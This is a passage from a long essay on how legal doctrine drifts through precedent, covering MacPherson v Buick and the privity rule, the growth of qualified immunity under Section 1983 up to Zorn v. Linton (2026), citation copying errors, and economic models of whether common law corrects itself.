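Cardozo's (1916) opinion in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* allowed MacPherson to recover. Cardozo reviewed the New York cases and treated *Thomas* as the foundation. The wheel and boiler decisions suggested a narrow reading of its principle, while the scaffold and urn decisions suggested a broader one. He conceded that the later cases might have extended the original rule, but wrote that "if so, this court is committed to the extension." He explained *Loop* by the buyer's acceptance of the risk and limited *Losee* to its special facts.

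The rule he drew from these cases no longer depends on a list of dangerous objects. A manufacturer must take care if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when badly made, and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. A car that could go fifty miles an hour plainly qualified. Buick also knew that the dealer, the only person the old rule protected, would almost certainly not use the car.

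Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented. The car had been going eight miles an hour when the wheel failed, and he argued that at that speed it was no more dangerous than a horse-drawn carriage with the same defect. Ruggles had used a defective wagon as his example of something outside the exception. Bartlett did not object to every extension, since he had written the court's opinion on the aerated water. But he thought this one went further than any previous case, and that the legislature should change the law if it was out of date.

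Cardozo also made the earlier cases sound firmer than they were. He wrote that the courts had held the scaffold builder and the urn manufacturer liable, but the judges in *Devlin* had ordered a new trial against the builder, and those in *Statler* had reversed the judgment because the jury had heard improper evidence. He also quoted a description of the urn as the court's own, although it came from Hiscock's summary of the plaintiff's argument. None of this was badly misleading, since both courts had accepted the legal basis of the claims. But a later judge who relied on his account would have thought New York had gone slightly further than it had.

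### Levi's three stages

Levi thought legal concepts often go through three stages. In the first, judges compare cases and try out phrases until a concept takes shape. In the second, the concept is more or less fixed, and judges decide whether new cases fall under it. In the third, after many such decisions, the concept no longer distinguishes the cases, and courts abandon or replace it.

The first stage, which includes the early guns, the coach and the poison, gave New York the phrase "imminently dangerous". In the second stage the courts excluded the wheel and the boiler from that category but included the scaffold, the bottle and the urn. By 1916 Buick's lawyers were arguing over the difference between inherent and imminent danger, which Cardozo dismissed as "verbal niceties". If the category includes a coffee urn but not a carriage, the label no longer explains much, and a court may as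 well ask directly whether someone should have foreseen the harm.

This describes the series well, but the stages are much easier to see afterwards. A lawyer who read *Losee* in 1873 could reasonably have expected the exception to shrink until it covered only poisons and weapons. Levi's scheme also doesn't predict where a concept will go next. In 1936 the New York Court of Appeals affirmed a judgment over a broken handle without giving reasons. Chief Judge Frederick Crane dissented because the decision would make manufacturers liable for every coffee pot and dishpan, and "there must be a limit somewhere." He wrote that a handle was different from an exploding urn, which would almost certainly hurt someone badly.

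### Why a chain of likenesses can travel

The relation "taller than" is transitive, which means that if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal, Ann must be taller than Cal. Similarity is not transitive, because Ben can resemble Ann in one way and Cal in another.

Suppose a court describes every product case by five yes-or-no features, and counts two cases as matching on a feature if both have it or both lack it. Here are six imaginary cases.

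| Case | Harmful even when well made? | Defect likely to kill? | Defect hidden? | Sold through a shop or dealer? | Victim using the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rat poison in a tin labelled flour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Car with a hidden crack in a wheel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Coffee pot with a hidden flaw in its handle | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Shop-bought chair with an obviously loose leg | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
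| 5. Similar chair that a carpenter sold directly to a landlord, with a lodger sitting in it | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 6. The same chair, falling on a lodger who is walking past | No | No | No | No | No |

Each case matches the one before it on four features out of five. If the court allows a claim whenever a new case is that close to any earlier successful one, it starts by allowing a claim for mislabelled poison and ends by allowing one for a chair that fell on someone's foot. Those two cases share none of the five features, yet the court never takes a larger step than the one from poison to the car.

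The result depends heavily on which earlier cases the court uses for comparison. If every new case had to match the poison on four features, only the car would qualify. If the court instead compared each new case with all the earlier successful ones and required an average of three matches, the coffee pot would pass with an average of 3.5. The shop-bought chair would just pass, because it matches the first three cases on two, three and four features. The carpenter's chair would average 2.5 and fail. Comparing with all the earlier successful cases therefore slows the movement here but doesn't prevent it.

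The real cases drifted less than this. The poison, the scaffold, the urn and the car all put someone other than the buyer in serious and foreseeable danger, so Cardozo could identify a feature they shared. But wagons had been the standard example of a product outside the exception, and by 1916 the exception covered a car with a defective wheel.

### How small steps lower resistance

Non-transitivity explains how small steps can take the law a long way, but not why judges would allow it. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) offers some reasons. It defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision someone might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make a decision that person opposes. Its main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. Registration might persuade people that owning a gun is a privilege, or seem too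 minor to be worth opposing. It might also give the government a list of houses to search. These are separate mechanisms, and in this example Volokh finds plausible only those that make confiscation cheaper or legally easier.

Two of his other mechanisms fit judges better. One is attitude change, in which people take a rule's existence as evidence that the rule is good. The other is tolerance of small changes. Volokh explains in *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* that legal rules are often vague at the margins, which leaves room to extend them a little. A judge who went straight from the mail coach to the Buick would have had to reject the English rule openly, but going from an exploding urn to a collapsing car looks like ordinary judicial work, and the next judge can then use the car case as precedent.

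Volokh stresses that this can happen even where a principled line is available, because later judges may not draw it. Bartlett offered a usable line in 1916, and none of his colleagues adopted it. Slippery slopes would be rare if everyone were fully rational and had unlimited time, since people who opposed a result before the first step would normally oppose it afterwards. But judges, like voters, have limited time and use shortcuts. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, add that a step only has to make the next one more likely, not inevitable.

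It is hard to know whether the intermediate cases caused the result in *MacPherson*. The best evidence is *Cadillac v. Johnson*, a federal decision from the year before, in which the driver of another car with a defective wheel sued its manufacturer and lost. New York's judges regarded *Devlin* as settled law, but the federal court did not have to follow it, and the judge who wrote the leading federal opinion on the subject had conceded that his view conflicted with it. This contrast suggests that *Devlin* mattered. However, the judges may simply have disagreed about manufacturers, and Kentucky's highest court had already reached a result closer to New York's.

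### Whether the change was a mistake

Most lawyers think *MacPherson* improved the law. The title of Columbia Magazine's *How a Broken Wheel Led to the Birth of Modern Product-Liability Law* reflects the case's usual reputation, and *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) quotes a leading textbook that credits Cardozo with substantially abolishing the privity rule in negligence cases.

They have good reasons, because the old rule could leave an injured person with nobody to sue. Winterbottom had no claim against the Postmaster-General either, and Lord Abinger, who presided, accepted that he might have no remedy. Alderson answered that Winterbottom could have made himself a party to the supply contract, but that is hardly realistic for a coachman and even less so for someone buying a mass-produced car. The manufacturer is also usually in the best position to find a hidden defect. Modern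 law often lets injured passengers and passers-by sue, which Abinger thought absurd but few people do now.

The slow pace also had advantages. No judge in 1842 could have written a sensible rule for cars. By deciding one injury at a time, the New York courts learned where privity worked badly, and they could correct a decision like *Losee* without rewriting everything else. Judges had also made the privity rule themselves, so abandoning it did not override a legislature. The rule that courts applied ended up very far from where it began, and most of the change was probably for the better. Drift alone therefore does not prove error, although whether case law improves on average is a separate question.

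The defence is weaker as an argument for the method. The same kind of reasoning that led to the Buick decision had earlier left the boiler's victims without a claim. Bartlett's objection also still stands despite the good result, because a legislature could have debated how far manufacturers' liability should go before the rule applied to anyone. The courts left that question to later cases, and twenty years later they were still disputing it in a case about a broken handle.

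### Whether analogy constrains anything

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander would say that the comparisons never decided these cases. In *Bad Beginnings*, he argues that law has no distinctive form of reasoning by analogy. Any two things are alike in countless ways. The boiler was like a chair because it was safe until it broke, and like poison because it could kill people who had never dealt with its maker. To choose between these similarities, a judge needs a rule or a view about what the law should be. Once the judge has one, the comparison adds nothing. Alexander adds that if such reasoning did exist, bad early decisions would deform it. Schauer and Spellman, in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, also count Richard Posner and Dworkin among those who challenge the traditional view of legal analogy.

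The imaginary cases above partly support him. A court that required a hidden defect would have stopped at the coffee pot, but counting matching features gives a court no reason to require one. Alexander and Emily Sherwin, in *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008), conclude that precedents constrain judges only through rules. *AARM Wrestling* describes one version of this approach, in which each rule is strict, comes from a single past case and determines the outcome. A later court must apply the rule or overrule it. Alexander and Sherwin admit that their approach cannot account for distinguishing, but they think this is a small drawback compared with the benefit of real constraint.

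Sherwin (1999), in *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law*, had earlier defended analogy on practical grounds, agreeing that its benefits do not depend on its rational force. Looking for analogies makes judges study many past decisions, which pools the work of many people and corrects a tendency to dismiss what earlier courts did. It also keeps change gradual, which is less reassuring if gradual changes are the ones people fail to resist.

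Stevens (2016) argues that analogy can constrain judges. On this account, an argument from precedent combines an analogy with a rule that like cases must follow the earlier decision. A judge who wants a different result has to find a fault in that argument, as would anyone hearing it in a discussion. Bartlett had to do this in 1916, when he wanted to keep the privity rule but could not ignore the scaffold case. He argued that the court in that case must have considered the scaffold inherently dangerous. The precedent limited what he could plausibly say, although it did not decide his vote.

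Strict rules cause problems too. Alderson's rule was very strict, and New York's courts accepted it before they began making exceptions. Applying it without exception would have stopped the chain of analogies at the first step, but it would also have denied Mary Ann Thomas a claim against the man who sold the mislabelled poison.

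## Official immunity under Section 1983: case law that left its statute behind

The New York judges who dismantled the privity rule were changing judge-made law, but Section 1983 is an act of Congress. It provides that "every person" who uses state authority to deprive someone of a constitutional right "shall be liable to the party injured". The text lists no exceptions, yet a police officer who violates the Constitution often owes no damages unless an earlier court has held very similar conduct unconstitutional. Lawyers call this protection qualified immunity, to distinguish it from the absolute immunity that protects judges and legislators however badly they behave.

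Congress passed the statute in 1871, when officials in parts of the South were ignoring violence against newly freed black citizens or taking part in it. Hardly anyone sued under the statute for most of the next century, so the question of whether officials had a defence rarely came up. The Supreme Court then developed an immunity defence over about forty years, usually starting from its previous decision.

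### A defence borrowed from tort law

The Court made the first exception in 1951, when it held in *Tenney v. Brandhove* that people could not use the statute to sue state legislators over their legislative work. Legislators had enjoyed that protection for centuries, and the Court did not believe Congress would have abolished it through general words alone. *Qualified Immunity's Flawed Foundation* (Reinert, 2023) traces much of the reasoning in the next case to *Tenney*.

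In 1961 police in Jackson, Mississippi, arrested a group of black and white Episcopal clergymen who had entered a whites-only waiting room at a bus terminal. A local judge gave each of them the maximum sentence of four months in jail and a $200 fine. The convictions did not stand on appeal, and the clergymen sued the judge and the officers. In *Pierson v. Ray* (1967), the Supreme Court held that the judge was absolutely immune. Following *Tenney*, it presumed that if Congress had wanted to remove a well-established immunity, it would have said so specifically.

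The officers needed a different argument, because the common law had never given police absolute immunity. It did protect an officer who arrested someone with good reason, even if the suspect turned out to be innocent. The Court extended this protection to an officer who reasonably enforces a statute that a court later strikes down, though it admitted the point was not free from doubt. The authorities it cited for this extension dated from 1943 to 1965, so they are weak evidence of what Congress assumed in 1871.

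In *Pierson*, the Court connected the officers' defence with the statute by quoting a sentence from *Monroe v. Pape*, the 1961 decision that had revived Section 1983. According to that sentence, courts should read the statute against a background of tort law that makes people responsible for the natural consequences of their actions. In *Monroe*, the Court had used it in the plaintiffs' favour, to explain why they did not have to prove that the officers specifically intended to violate a right.

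The *Pierson* opinion quotes the whole statute in a footnote but bases its conclusion on what the statute omits. Justice William Douglas, the only dissenter, objected to the judge's immunity, arguing that most people would take "every person" to include judges. Opponents of the 1871 bill had complained in Congress that it would make judges liable, but Congress passed it without an exemption.

The new defence was fairly modest. It applied to arrests, and an officer who acted in bad faith could not use it. The Court also sent the ministers' case back for a new trial, which they could still win.

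### From arrests to every official

The statute's purpose played a larger part in *Scheuer v. Rhodes* (1974). The estates of three students killed at Kent State University in 1970 sued the governor of Ohio, officers of the National Guard and the university's president. An appeals court rejected the claims because it thought executive officials were absolutely immune. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that Congress had aimed the statute at people who misuse state power and that absolute immunity for them would make the statute meaningless.

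But the Court also announced that officials throughout the executive branch have a qualified immunity, which is broader for those with more discretion. It took the idea of good faith from *Pierson*, where the defence had come from the law of arrest, and applied it to decisions such as calling out troops. The Court now justified the immunity mainly on policy grounds, reasoning that officials have to act quickly and that fear of lawsuits might stop them from acting at all. It based the view that higher officials need more room on an earlier defamation opinion that had nothing to do with Section 1983.

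The following year, the Supreme Court extended the immunity to school board members who had expelled students, in *Wood v. Strickland*. The Court cited public policy and common-law tradition as "recognized in our prior decisions" (quoted in the online casebook chapter *Qualified Immunity Test*). By this point the Court was taking the common law largely from its own opinions.

*Wood* also added a condition that favoured plaintiffs. According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, board members would lose their immunity if they knew or should have known that they were violating a student's rights. To keep immunity, an official therefore had to pass two tests, one about state of mind and one about what a reasonable person would have known about the law.

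In *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982) the Supreme Court dropped the test of an official's motive, because disputes about motive had too often forced weak claims to go to trial. From then on, officials would be immune unless they violated "clearly established" rights that a reasonable person would have known about. *Wood* had added this as a second way to lose immunity, and *Harlow* made it the only way. An official who acted out of spite could now be immune if the law was unclear, although good faith had been the basis of the defence in *Pierson*.

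Five years later, *Anderson v. Creighton* addressed how specifically courts must define the established right. An FBI agent had searched a family's home without a warrant while looking for a bank robber. The lower court thought the right against such searches was clear enough, but the Supreme Court considered that description too general. The right had to be clear enough for a reasonable official to understand that the agent's particular conduct violated it. As in the case of the snail in the ginger beer, the result now depended on how broadly a court described the earlier law.

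In *Anderson*, the Court conceded that *Harlow* had rebuilt immunity on principles absent from the common law. The defendants were federal officials, two White House aides in *Harlow* and the FBI agent in *Anderson*, so neither case fell under Section 1983, which covers people acting under state authority. The Court therefore had no reason to consult the statute's text when it wrote the modern test, which it then applied to Section 1983 suits as well. *When is a Right Clearly Established?*, another chapter of the casebook, reproduces a later opinion that describes the sequence from *Scheuer* through *Wood* to *Harlow* as a series of changes to the Court's own standard.

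### Questions that courts leave open

Since *Harlow*, a plaintiff's chance of winning has depended on earlier decisions. A court facing a claim of immunity can ask whether the official violated the Constitution and whether the law was clearly established at the time. If the law was not clearly established, the official wins even if he violated the Constitution. But the law never becomes clearly established unless some court decides the constitutional question.

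In *Saucier v. Katz* (2001), the Supreme Court told lower courts to decide the constitutional question first. Judges complained that this forced them to resolve hard questions that made no difference to the result. In *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), the Court gave way, keeping the two questions but letting judges start with either. It justified the change by the ordinary preference for avoiding unnecessary constitutional rulings, and the statute's wording played no part in this decision either.

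Suppose officers in one region keep using a new restraint that is unconstitutional, and each victim sues. If the court always decides whether the restraint is constitutional, the first officer is immune because there was no precedent, and the second is liable. If the court decides that question in only one case in four, chosen at random, the first ruling comes on average in the fourth case. The officer in that case is also immune, so an average of four victims go without damages before anyone can recover. If courts also treat ten slight variations on the restraint as ten separate questions, the average total rises to forty.

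Real courts don't choose at random, and an official may stop using a restraint before any court condemns it. Still, Reinert cites empirical evidence that courts often leave the constitutional question undecided. Don Willett, a federal appeals judge, wrote, "Important constitutional questions go unanswered precisely because those questions are yet unanswered," in an opinion quoted in Techdirt's *Sotomayor Trashes SCOTUS Majority For Cherry-Picking Qualified Immunity Cases To Reverse* (2026).

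Techdirt also reports a case in which the appeals court did decide whether officers had violated the Constitution. Staff at a prison in Green Bay, Wisconsin, put Antonio Smith, who was on hunger strike, in an unheated cell for 23 hours with nothing to wear but a small towel. The temperature fell to 25°F (about −4°C). The court held that the officers had violated the ban on cruel and unusual punishment, but granted them immunity because it had never decided a closely analogous case. The next officer in that region who does the same thing should be liable, but Smith lost, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in June 2026.

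Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented from the refusal. She argued that the law was already clear, pointing to a 2006 decision by the same appeals court about a prisoner left naked for five days in a cell with cool air blowing into it. The two cases differed in duration and temperature, and immunity depended on whether those differences mattered.

### The Court's position in 2026

The Supreme Court gave its fullest recent statement of the test on 23 March 2026, in a case about a 2015 sit-in at the Vermont capitol. Shela Linton, one of the protesters, refused to leave. Sergeant Jacob Zorn twisted her arm behind her back, put pressure on her wrist and lifted her to her feet. She said he had permanently injured her wrist and shoulder. An appeals court let her take the claim to a jury, relying on its own 2004 decision about police who used wristlocks on anti-abortion protesters.

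In *Zorn v. Linton* (2026), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in an unsigned opinion, over three dissents. The Court held that a plaintiff must generally identify a case in which an officer in similar circumstances "was held to have violated" the Constitution. The 2004 decision did not qualify because it had sent the protesters' claims to a jury to resolve disputed facts, without holding that any officer had violated the Constitution. Zorn had also warned Linton before applying more force.

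Sotomayor, again in dissent, answered that the police in 2004 had given warnings too, and that Zorn gave none before he first took hold of Linton's arm. In her view the majority was in effect demanding an identical case, which *Anderson* had said was unnecessary. She also accused the Court of being quick to correct rulings against officers and slow to correct rulings in their favour. If she is right, the Court's choice of cases will push the doctrine towards immunity even if it decides each case carefully.

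Requiring an actual holding further limits the stock of precedent. Many disputes over police force turn on facts that only a jury can settle, and jury verdicts are not precedent. The Supreme Court also did not decide whether Zorn's wristlock was excessive, so the next officer who does the same thing can raise the same defence. It left open in a footnote whether appeals-court decisions can clearly establish the law at all.

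The majority supported its statement of the immunity rule with five of the court's own decisions, the oldest from 2015. Section 1983 appears only as the law under which Linton sued. The dissent disputed how to apply the test but did not address where it came from.

In June 2026 the Court let a suit proceed against a former Los Angeles officer who had shot and killed a man holding a knife, as *Supreme Court Says Former Los Angeles Police Officer May be Sued* (2026) reported. But it did so by declining to hear the case, which sets no precedent, so the test in *Zorn* remains the law.

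### Copying errors

Judges gave reasons for each of the changes described so far. The text of a rule can also change because someone copies it inaccurately or shortens it, and later readers treat the copy as the original.

The 1871 act contained sixteen words that are no longer in Section 1983. They made officials liable regardless of any state law, custom or usage "to the contrary". The words disappeared in 1874, when Congress replaced its scattered statutes with a single compilation, the Revised Statutes. Reinert argues that a clause overriding contrary state law would also have overridden official immunity, because any immunity that state officials had in 1871 came mostly from state common law. *Pierson* had found no clear sign that Congress wanted to abolish common-law immunities, but on Reinert's account the original act contained one.

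William Baude, a law professor who criticizes qualified immunity himself, thinks this argument is hasty. In a 2023 Volokh Conspiracy blog post, *Codifiers' Errors and 42 U.S.C. 1983*, he points out that Congress enacted the 1874 text and repealed the older one, so the shorter version is the law even if a drafter made a mistake. The same revision, apparently also by accident, expanded the statute's protection from rights under the Constitution to rights under "the Constitution and laws". The Supreme Court enforced the added words in 1980, and it is hard to see why courts should keep an accidental addition but undo an accidental deletion. On the other side, *A Textualist Response to Two Texts* (2025) notes that Congress reviews such revisions only cursorily before voting on them.

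On a third account, there was no mistake. According to *Section 1983 (Still) Displaces Qualified Immunity* (Jaicomo and Nelson, 2026), the three lawyers who drafted the revision cut the clause to save space, as state codifiers often did. Legislatures of the time added such clauses to make doubly sure that courts would apply a statute as written. Removing one therefore did not change the statute's meaning, and "every person" still meant every person. The Supreme Court later called the removal of a nearly identical clause from a neighbouring statute immaterial.

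The omission probably made *Pierson* easier to write, but it can't fully explain the decision. Jaicomo and Nelson found at least eleven Supreme Court majority opinions that quote or discuss the missing clause, including *Monroe*, and the ministers' lawyers mentioned it in their brief. Anyone who looked up the original act could have found the clause, but courts and lawyers normally start from the current code.

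Case law offers many more opportunities for this kind of error because judges constantly copy from one another. *Untangling Unreliable Citations* (Alsbrook, 2024) describes an example from Kansas. A federal rule lets one side in a lawsuit question a company through a representative if it describes the topics with "reasonable particularity". One Kansas judge wrote "painstaking specificity" instead. Other judges and lawyers repeated the phrase without checking its source, and it became a stricter standard that courts applied to people suing corporations, though nobody had argued for a stricter rule and won. Kansas courts are now split over what the rule requires. Repetition also made the phrase look better supported than it was, since a lawyer who finds it in ten opinions may not notice that all ten depend on the first.

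Alsbrook also worries about the newer practice of marking quotations "(cleaned up)". Since 2017, some lawyers and judges have used this label to show that they removed brackets, ellipses and internal quotation marks to make a passage easier to read. Jack Metzler, the lawyer who proposed the label, intended only cosmetic changes, but the removed marks show readers where someone has altered a text.

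In *Pierson*, the Supreme Court had said that officers who reasonably believed in good faith that an arrest was constitutional would win even though it was in fact unconstitutional. When the Court quoted that sentence in *Scheuer* in 1974, it inserted the words "without probable cause, and" before "unconstitutional". Chief Justice Warren Burger put the addition in brackets and may only have meant to clarify the point. But *Pierson* had described the defence as good faith *and* probable cause, and the longer sentence suggests that an officer could win without probable cause. A lawyer who copied the passage from *Scheuer* and cleaned it up by removing the brackets would wrongly attribute the extra words to *Pierson*.

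Alsbrook recommends that lawyers read the case they cite, then the case it cites, and so on. That would catch a misquotation, but it would not have stopped the move from *Pierson* to *Harlow*, because the Court knew it was changing the test and explained why.

### Text or settled precedent

Baude (2018), in *Is Qualified Immunity Unlawful?*, argues that the doctrine has no adequate legal basis. Justices have justified it as continuing a good-faith defence from the common law, but Baude concludes that the common law had no such general defence. They have also said that it makes up for an earlier decision that read the statute too broadly, and that it gives officials fair warning, much as criminal law does for defendants. He concludes that the earlier decision was not a mistake and that the criminal-law principle does not carry over. He thinks qualified immunity would not be the best response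 even if he were wrong on all three points.

Defenders of official immunity point out that judges and legislators had long-standing protection in 1871, and it is reasonable to suppose that Congress took some of it for granted. This is a good argument for *Tenney* and a fair one for the judge's immunity in *Pierson*. It gives less support to a rule that protects a prison officer when no earlier case involved a similar temperature.

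A more ambitious defence is that the doctrine need not match the text. *Qualified Immunity and Statutory Interpretation*, a reply to Baude, argues that Section 1983 is a "common law statute", which courts may develop case by case under different rules from those they apply to ordinary legislation. If so, distance from the 1871 wording is not a fault, because Congress left the details to judges. But in defending *Pierson*, the Court claimed to be following what Congress had intended, not developing the statute itself. The words "shall be liable" also seem to require judges to impose liability rather than let them decide who should be liable.

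*Defending Qualified Immunity* concedes that the textual case against the doctrine looks compelling at first, but offers a practical reason to keep some defence, since unlimited damages could leave governments short of money for public services. Defenders add that Congress has not abolished the immunity since 1967, although it has amended Section 1983 for other purposes. This argument from acquiescence has some force, particularly since courts are usually more reluctant to overrule a reading of a statute than one of the Constitution, because legislators can correct the former themselves. But a bill can fail for many reasons other than approval of the existing law. The argument would also rest the doctrine on Congress's silence both in 1871 and after *Pierson*.

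Justice Clarence Thomas, who has expressed openness to reconsidering qualified immunity, criticised habits of this kind in September 2025. *Justice Clarence Thomas says legal precedents are not 'the gospel'* (Dwyer, 2025) reports that he compared some past justices to train passengers who never go to the front to see who is driving, and who might find an orangutan there. He was talking about precedent in general, but the description fits *Zorn*, in which nine justices disagreed about a test without discussing the statute it is supposed to apply.

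The usual reply is that stable rulings let people plan, even when some of them are wrong. Dallas's *SCOTUStoday for Thursday, October 2* presents Thomas's remarks alongside Justice Amy Coney Barrett's account of how the Court decides whether to overrule a precedent. The Court considers how serious the error is, whether the precedent has proved unworkable, whether later developments have undermined it, and who has relied on it. By Barrett's count, the current Court overrules about one precedent a term, compared with two and a half or three under Chief Justices Earl Warren and Warren Burger.

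Reliance is the strongest of these grounds for keeping qualified immunity. Cities have presumably set budgets and bought insurance on the assumption that many claims will fail. Michelman (2018), in *The Branch Best Qualified to Abolish Immunity*, accepts that officers and local governments rely on the doctrine, but argues that courts should give no weight to an interest in violating the Constitution. He also thinks the doctrine is unworkable, and that because the Supreme Court created it, the Court should repair it without waiting for Congress. His answer on reliance seems right for an officer who wants to be free to use excessive force, but it is less convincing for a town that has to pay for conduct nobody there knew was unlawful.

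Seto (2005), in *Originalism vs. Precedent*, offers a different reason to respect settled decisions. He argues that when a court goes back to the original text, it discards what people have learned since the text was written, and that the loss is greater for older texts. *Harlow* does reflect some learning, since the Court had seen how disputes about motive affected trials. But Reinert points to research, most notably by Joanna Schwartz, that undermines the Court's assumption that officials need this immunity to protect them from the threat of personal liability.

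Critics who want to return to the text also disagree about where that would lead. Some would restore the good-faith defence they believe existed in 1871, while Reinert, Jaicomo and Nelson would allow no qualified immunity at all.

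## Does case law correct itself? A theorem and 461 building disputes

Critics of qualified immunity want the Supreme Court or Congress to repair it. A long tradition in the economics of law holds that judge-made rules seldom need such intervention, because ordinary litigation gradually removes the bad ones. Economists usually call a rule bad if it is inefficient, meaning that it leaves people worse off in total than some other rule would. A rule on dog bites is inefficient, for example, if it makes the owners of harmless dogs take precautions that prevent almost no injuries. Efficiency is a different standard from faithfulness to a founding text, since a line of cases could become more efficient while moving further from its statute.

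### Why bad rules might end up in court

In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest separately explained how the law could improve even if judges had no interest in efficiency. Rubin's explanation relies on people who expect to face the same rule again. Suppose a rule costs a railway $100,000 a year in precautions and saves the neighbouring farmers only $60,000. The railway would gain more from changing the rule than the farmers would from keeping it, so it will keep going to court. Priest thought inefficient rules raise the stakes of each dispute, which makes people more likely to litigate instead of settling.

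If either is right, courts could decide at random and the law would still improve. Suppose people challenge a bad rule in 50% of the years it is in force and a good rule in 10%, and courts settle each challenge by tossing a coin. Courts then replace a bad rule in 25% of those years and a good one in 5%. In the long run, the good rule will be in force five-sixths of the time.

The weak point is the assumption that people challenge bad rules more often than good ones. The economists Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, argue that litigants also consider who the judges are. If a court is known to favour dog owners, owners will appeal against a good rule as readily as a bad one. If both rules were challenged equally often in the example above, the good rule would be in force only half the time.

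Hirsch (2005), in *Evolutionary Theories of Common Law Efficiency*, criticises a related theory, in which the side with more at stake spends more on its case and so tends to win. Stare decisis protects the existing rule whether or not it is efficient, so a challenger has to spend more than a defender. Courts also tend to change the law in small steps, so litigation might move a rule partway towards efficiency and stop when the next step costs more than it is worth to anyone. And a litigant who pays for a better rule shares the benefit with everyone in the same position, while money spent on proving the facts helps only that litigant, so a sensible party will often spend on the facts instead.

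Judges who want efficient rules may also have only a biased sample of cases to learn from, because the rules already in force determine which disputes reach court. Rubin reports this objection, made by Gillian Hadfield, in a later survey of the field. Zywicki (2002) writes in *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law* that private litigation has been used to explain both the common law's early tendency towards efficiency and its more recent movement away from it. Something besides litigation must then determine which way the law moves.

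### Cardozo's hope

Cardozo made a second optimistic argument in *Adherence to Precedent*, a 1921 lecture. He accepted that judges can never fully escape their own sympathies, but he thought that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another." Judges differ in how much weight they give to history or social utility and in how willing they are to change the law. He argued that together they produce law that is steadier and better on average than any of them would produce alone.

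Cardozo's own decision in *MacPherson* led to a good example of correction. In 1915 a federal appeals court had rejected a similar claim against Cadillac, holding that the trial judge should have dismissed it. The next trial judge did dismiss it, on the same evidence. By the time the case returned to the appeals court a few years later, New York had decided *MacPherson*, and the federal court followed it, overruled itself and ruled against Cadillac.

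The lectures also describe doctrinal drift accurately. Cardozo observed that old doctrine often gives way so gradually that nobody sees the significance until lawyers find that the landscape has changed and their maps are useless. He was confident that this process removes errors and keeps what is sound. But he gave no reason why gradual change should remove more bad rulings than good ones, and biases cancel out only if they are spread fairly evenly on both sides.

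### Two judges and a dog

Gennaioli and Shleifer tried to supply that reason in *The Evolution of Common Law*, a companion article also published in 2007. In their model, judges have personal biases, and changing the law takes effort. A judge who dislikes a precedent cannot discard it but can distinguish it by making the result depend on a fact that the earlier court did not consider.

In their example, an unleashed dog bites someone, and the only two facts that matter are the dog's aggressiveness and how crowded the street is. Each is a number from 0 to 1, and all combinations are equally likely. A leash is worth the trouble whenever the two numbers add up to at least 1, so an ideal rule would make owners liable in exactly those cases.

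The first case raises only the dog's aggressiveness, so Judge Vance has to set a single threshold for it. She sympathises with victims, and thinks wrongly excusing an owner is four times as bad as wrongly holding one liable. The threshold that best fits her view is 0.2, which makes the owners of almost all dogs liable. The rule is wrong in 34% of possible cases, nearly always because it holds an owner liable for not using a leash on a quiet street.

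Judge Owens, who hears the next case, has exactly the opposite sympathies and would have chosen a threshold of 0.8. He has to keep Vance's threshold, but he can also make liability depend on crowding. He chooses the cut-offs that suit him best: owners of dogs above 0.2 are liable only if the crowding is at least 0.64, and owners of gentler dogs only if it is at least 0.96.

| Rule in force | Owners wrongly liable | Owners wrongly excused | All errors |
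|---|---|---|---|
| Vance's threshold alone | 32% | 2% | 34% |
| Vance's threshold, refined by Owens | 1% | 22% | 23% |
| Vance's threshold, refined by an impartial judge | 8.5% | 8.5% | 17% |

Owens wanted to help dog owners, yet he cut total errors by about a third, because a rule that uses two relevant facts can be more precise than a rule that uses one. Disagreement also gave him a reason to make the effort. By his own reckoning, he gained about eight times as much from the refinement as Vance, by her own reckoning, would have gained if she had heard the second case.

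Gennaioli and Shleifer's general result, which they call the Cardozo theorem, is that legal change through distinguishing improves the law on average, even when judges pursue their own aims. This is because opposing biases tend to offset each other and new facts make the rules more precise. The theorem does not imply that the law will become fully efficient.

Part of Vance's bias survives in the example because her threshold still divides dogs at 0.2. If an impartial judge had decided the first case and set the threshold at 0.5, Owens's refinement would have left errors in 17% of cases instead of 23%. No later judge can eliminate the extra errors without overruling Vance.

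The two biases also did not cancel within this line of cases. Vance's rule favoured victims, but the refined rule strongly favours owners. If Owens had come first and Vance second, the figures would be reversed, with 22% of owners wrongly liable and 1% wrongly excused. The biases cancel only on average across the two possible orders, and a legal system follows only one of them, so its rule stays biased.

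A particular refinement can also make the law worse. Suppose Vance was right that wrongly excusing an owner is four times as bad as the opposite error. Then 0.2 was the best single threshold, and Owens's change more than doubles the social loss, even though it reduces the number of errors.

### Overruling and the cost of persuasion

The results are much worse if judges may replace a threshold outright. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's overruling model, a judge does so whenever the current rule is far enough from the one they prefer to justify the effort. With Vance, Owens and an impartial colleague who prefers 0.5, the outcome depends on how much effort overruling takes. If it takes a lot, whichever rule comes first lasts forever. If it takes less, Vance and Owens overrule each other whenever they get the chance, and the threshold jumps between 0.2 and 0.8. The impartial judge's rule would last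 if it came first, but neither of the other two rules is far enough from 0.5 for that judge to replace it. If overruling takes even less effort, all three replace one another's rules indefinitely.

None of this tends to improve the law, because a biased judge is as willing to overrule a good precedent as an impartial judge is to overrule a bad one. A biased judge who looks ahead might choose a milder rule so that colleagues leave it alone, but this moves the law towards efficiency only if enough of those colleagues are impartial. The law can settle on the efficient rule if impartial judges find overruling easier than biased ones do and the biased ones are not too extreme. Gennaioli and Shleifer doubt that this is common, and they think the most biased judges may well be the most active in politically charged fields.

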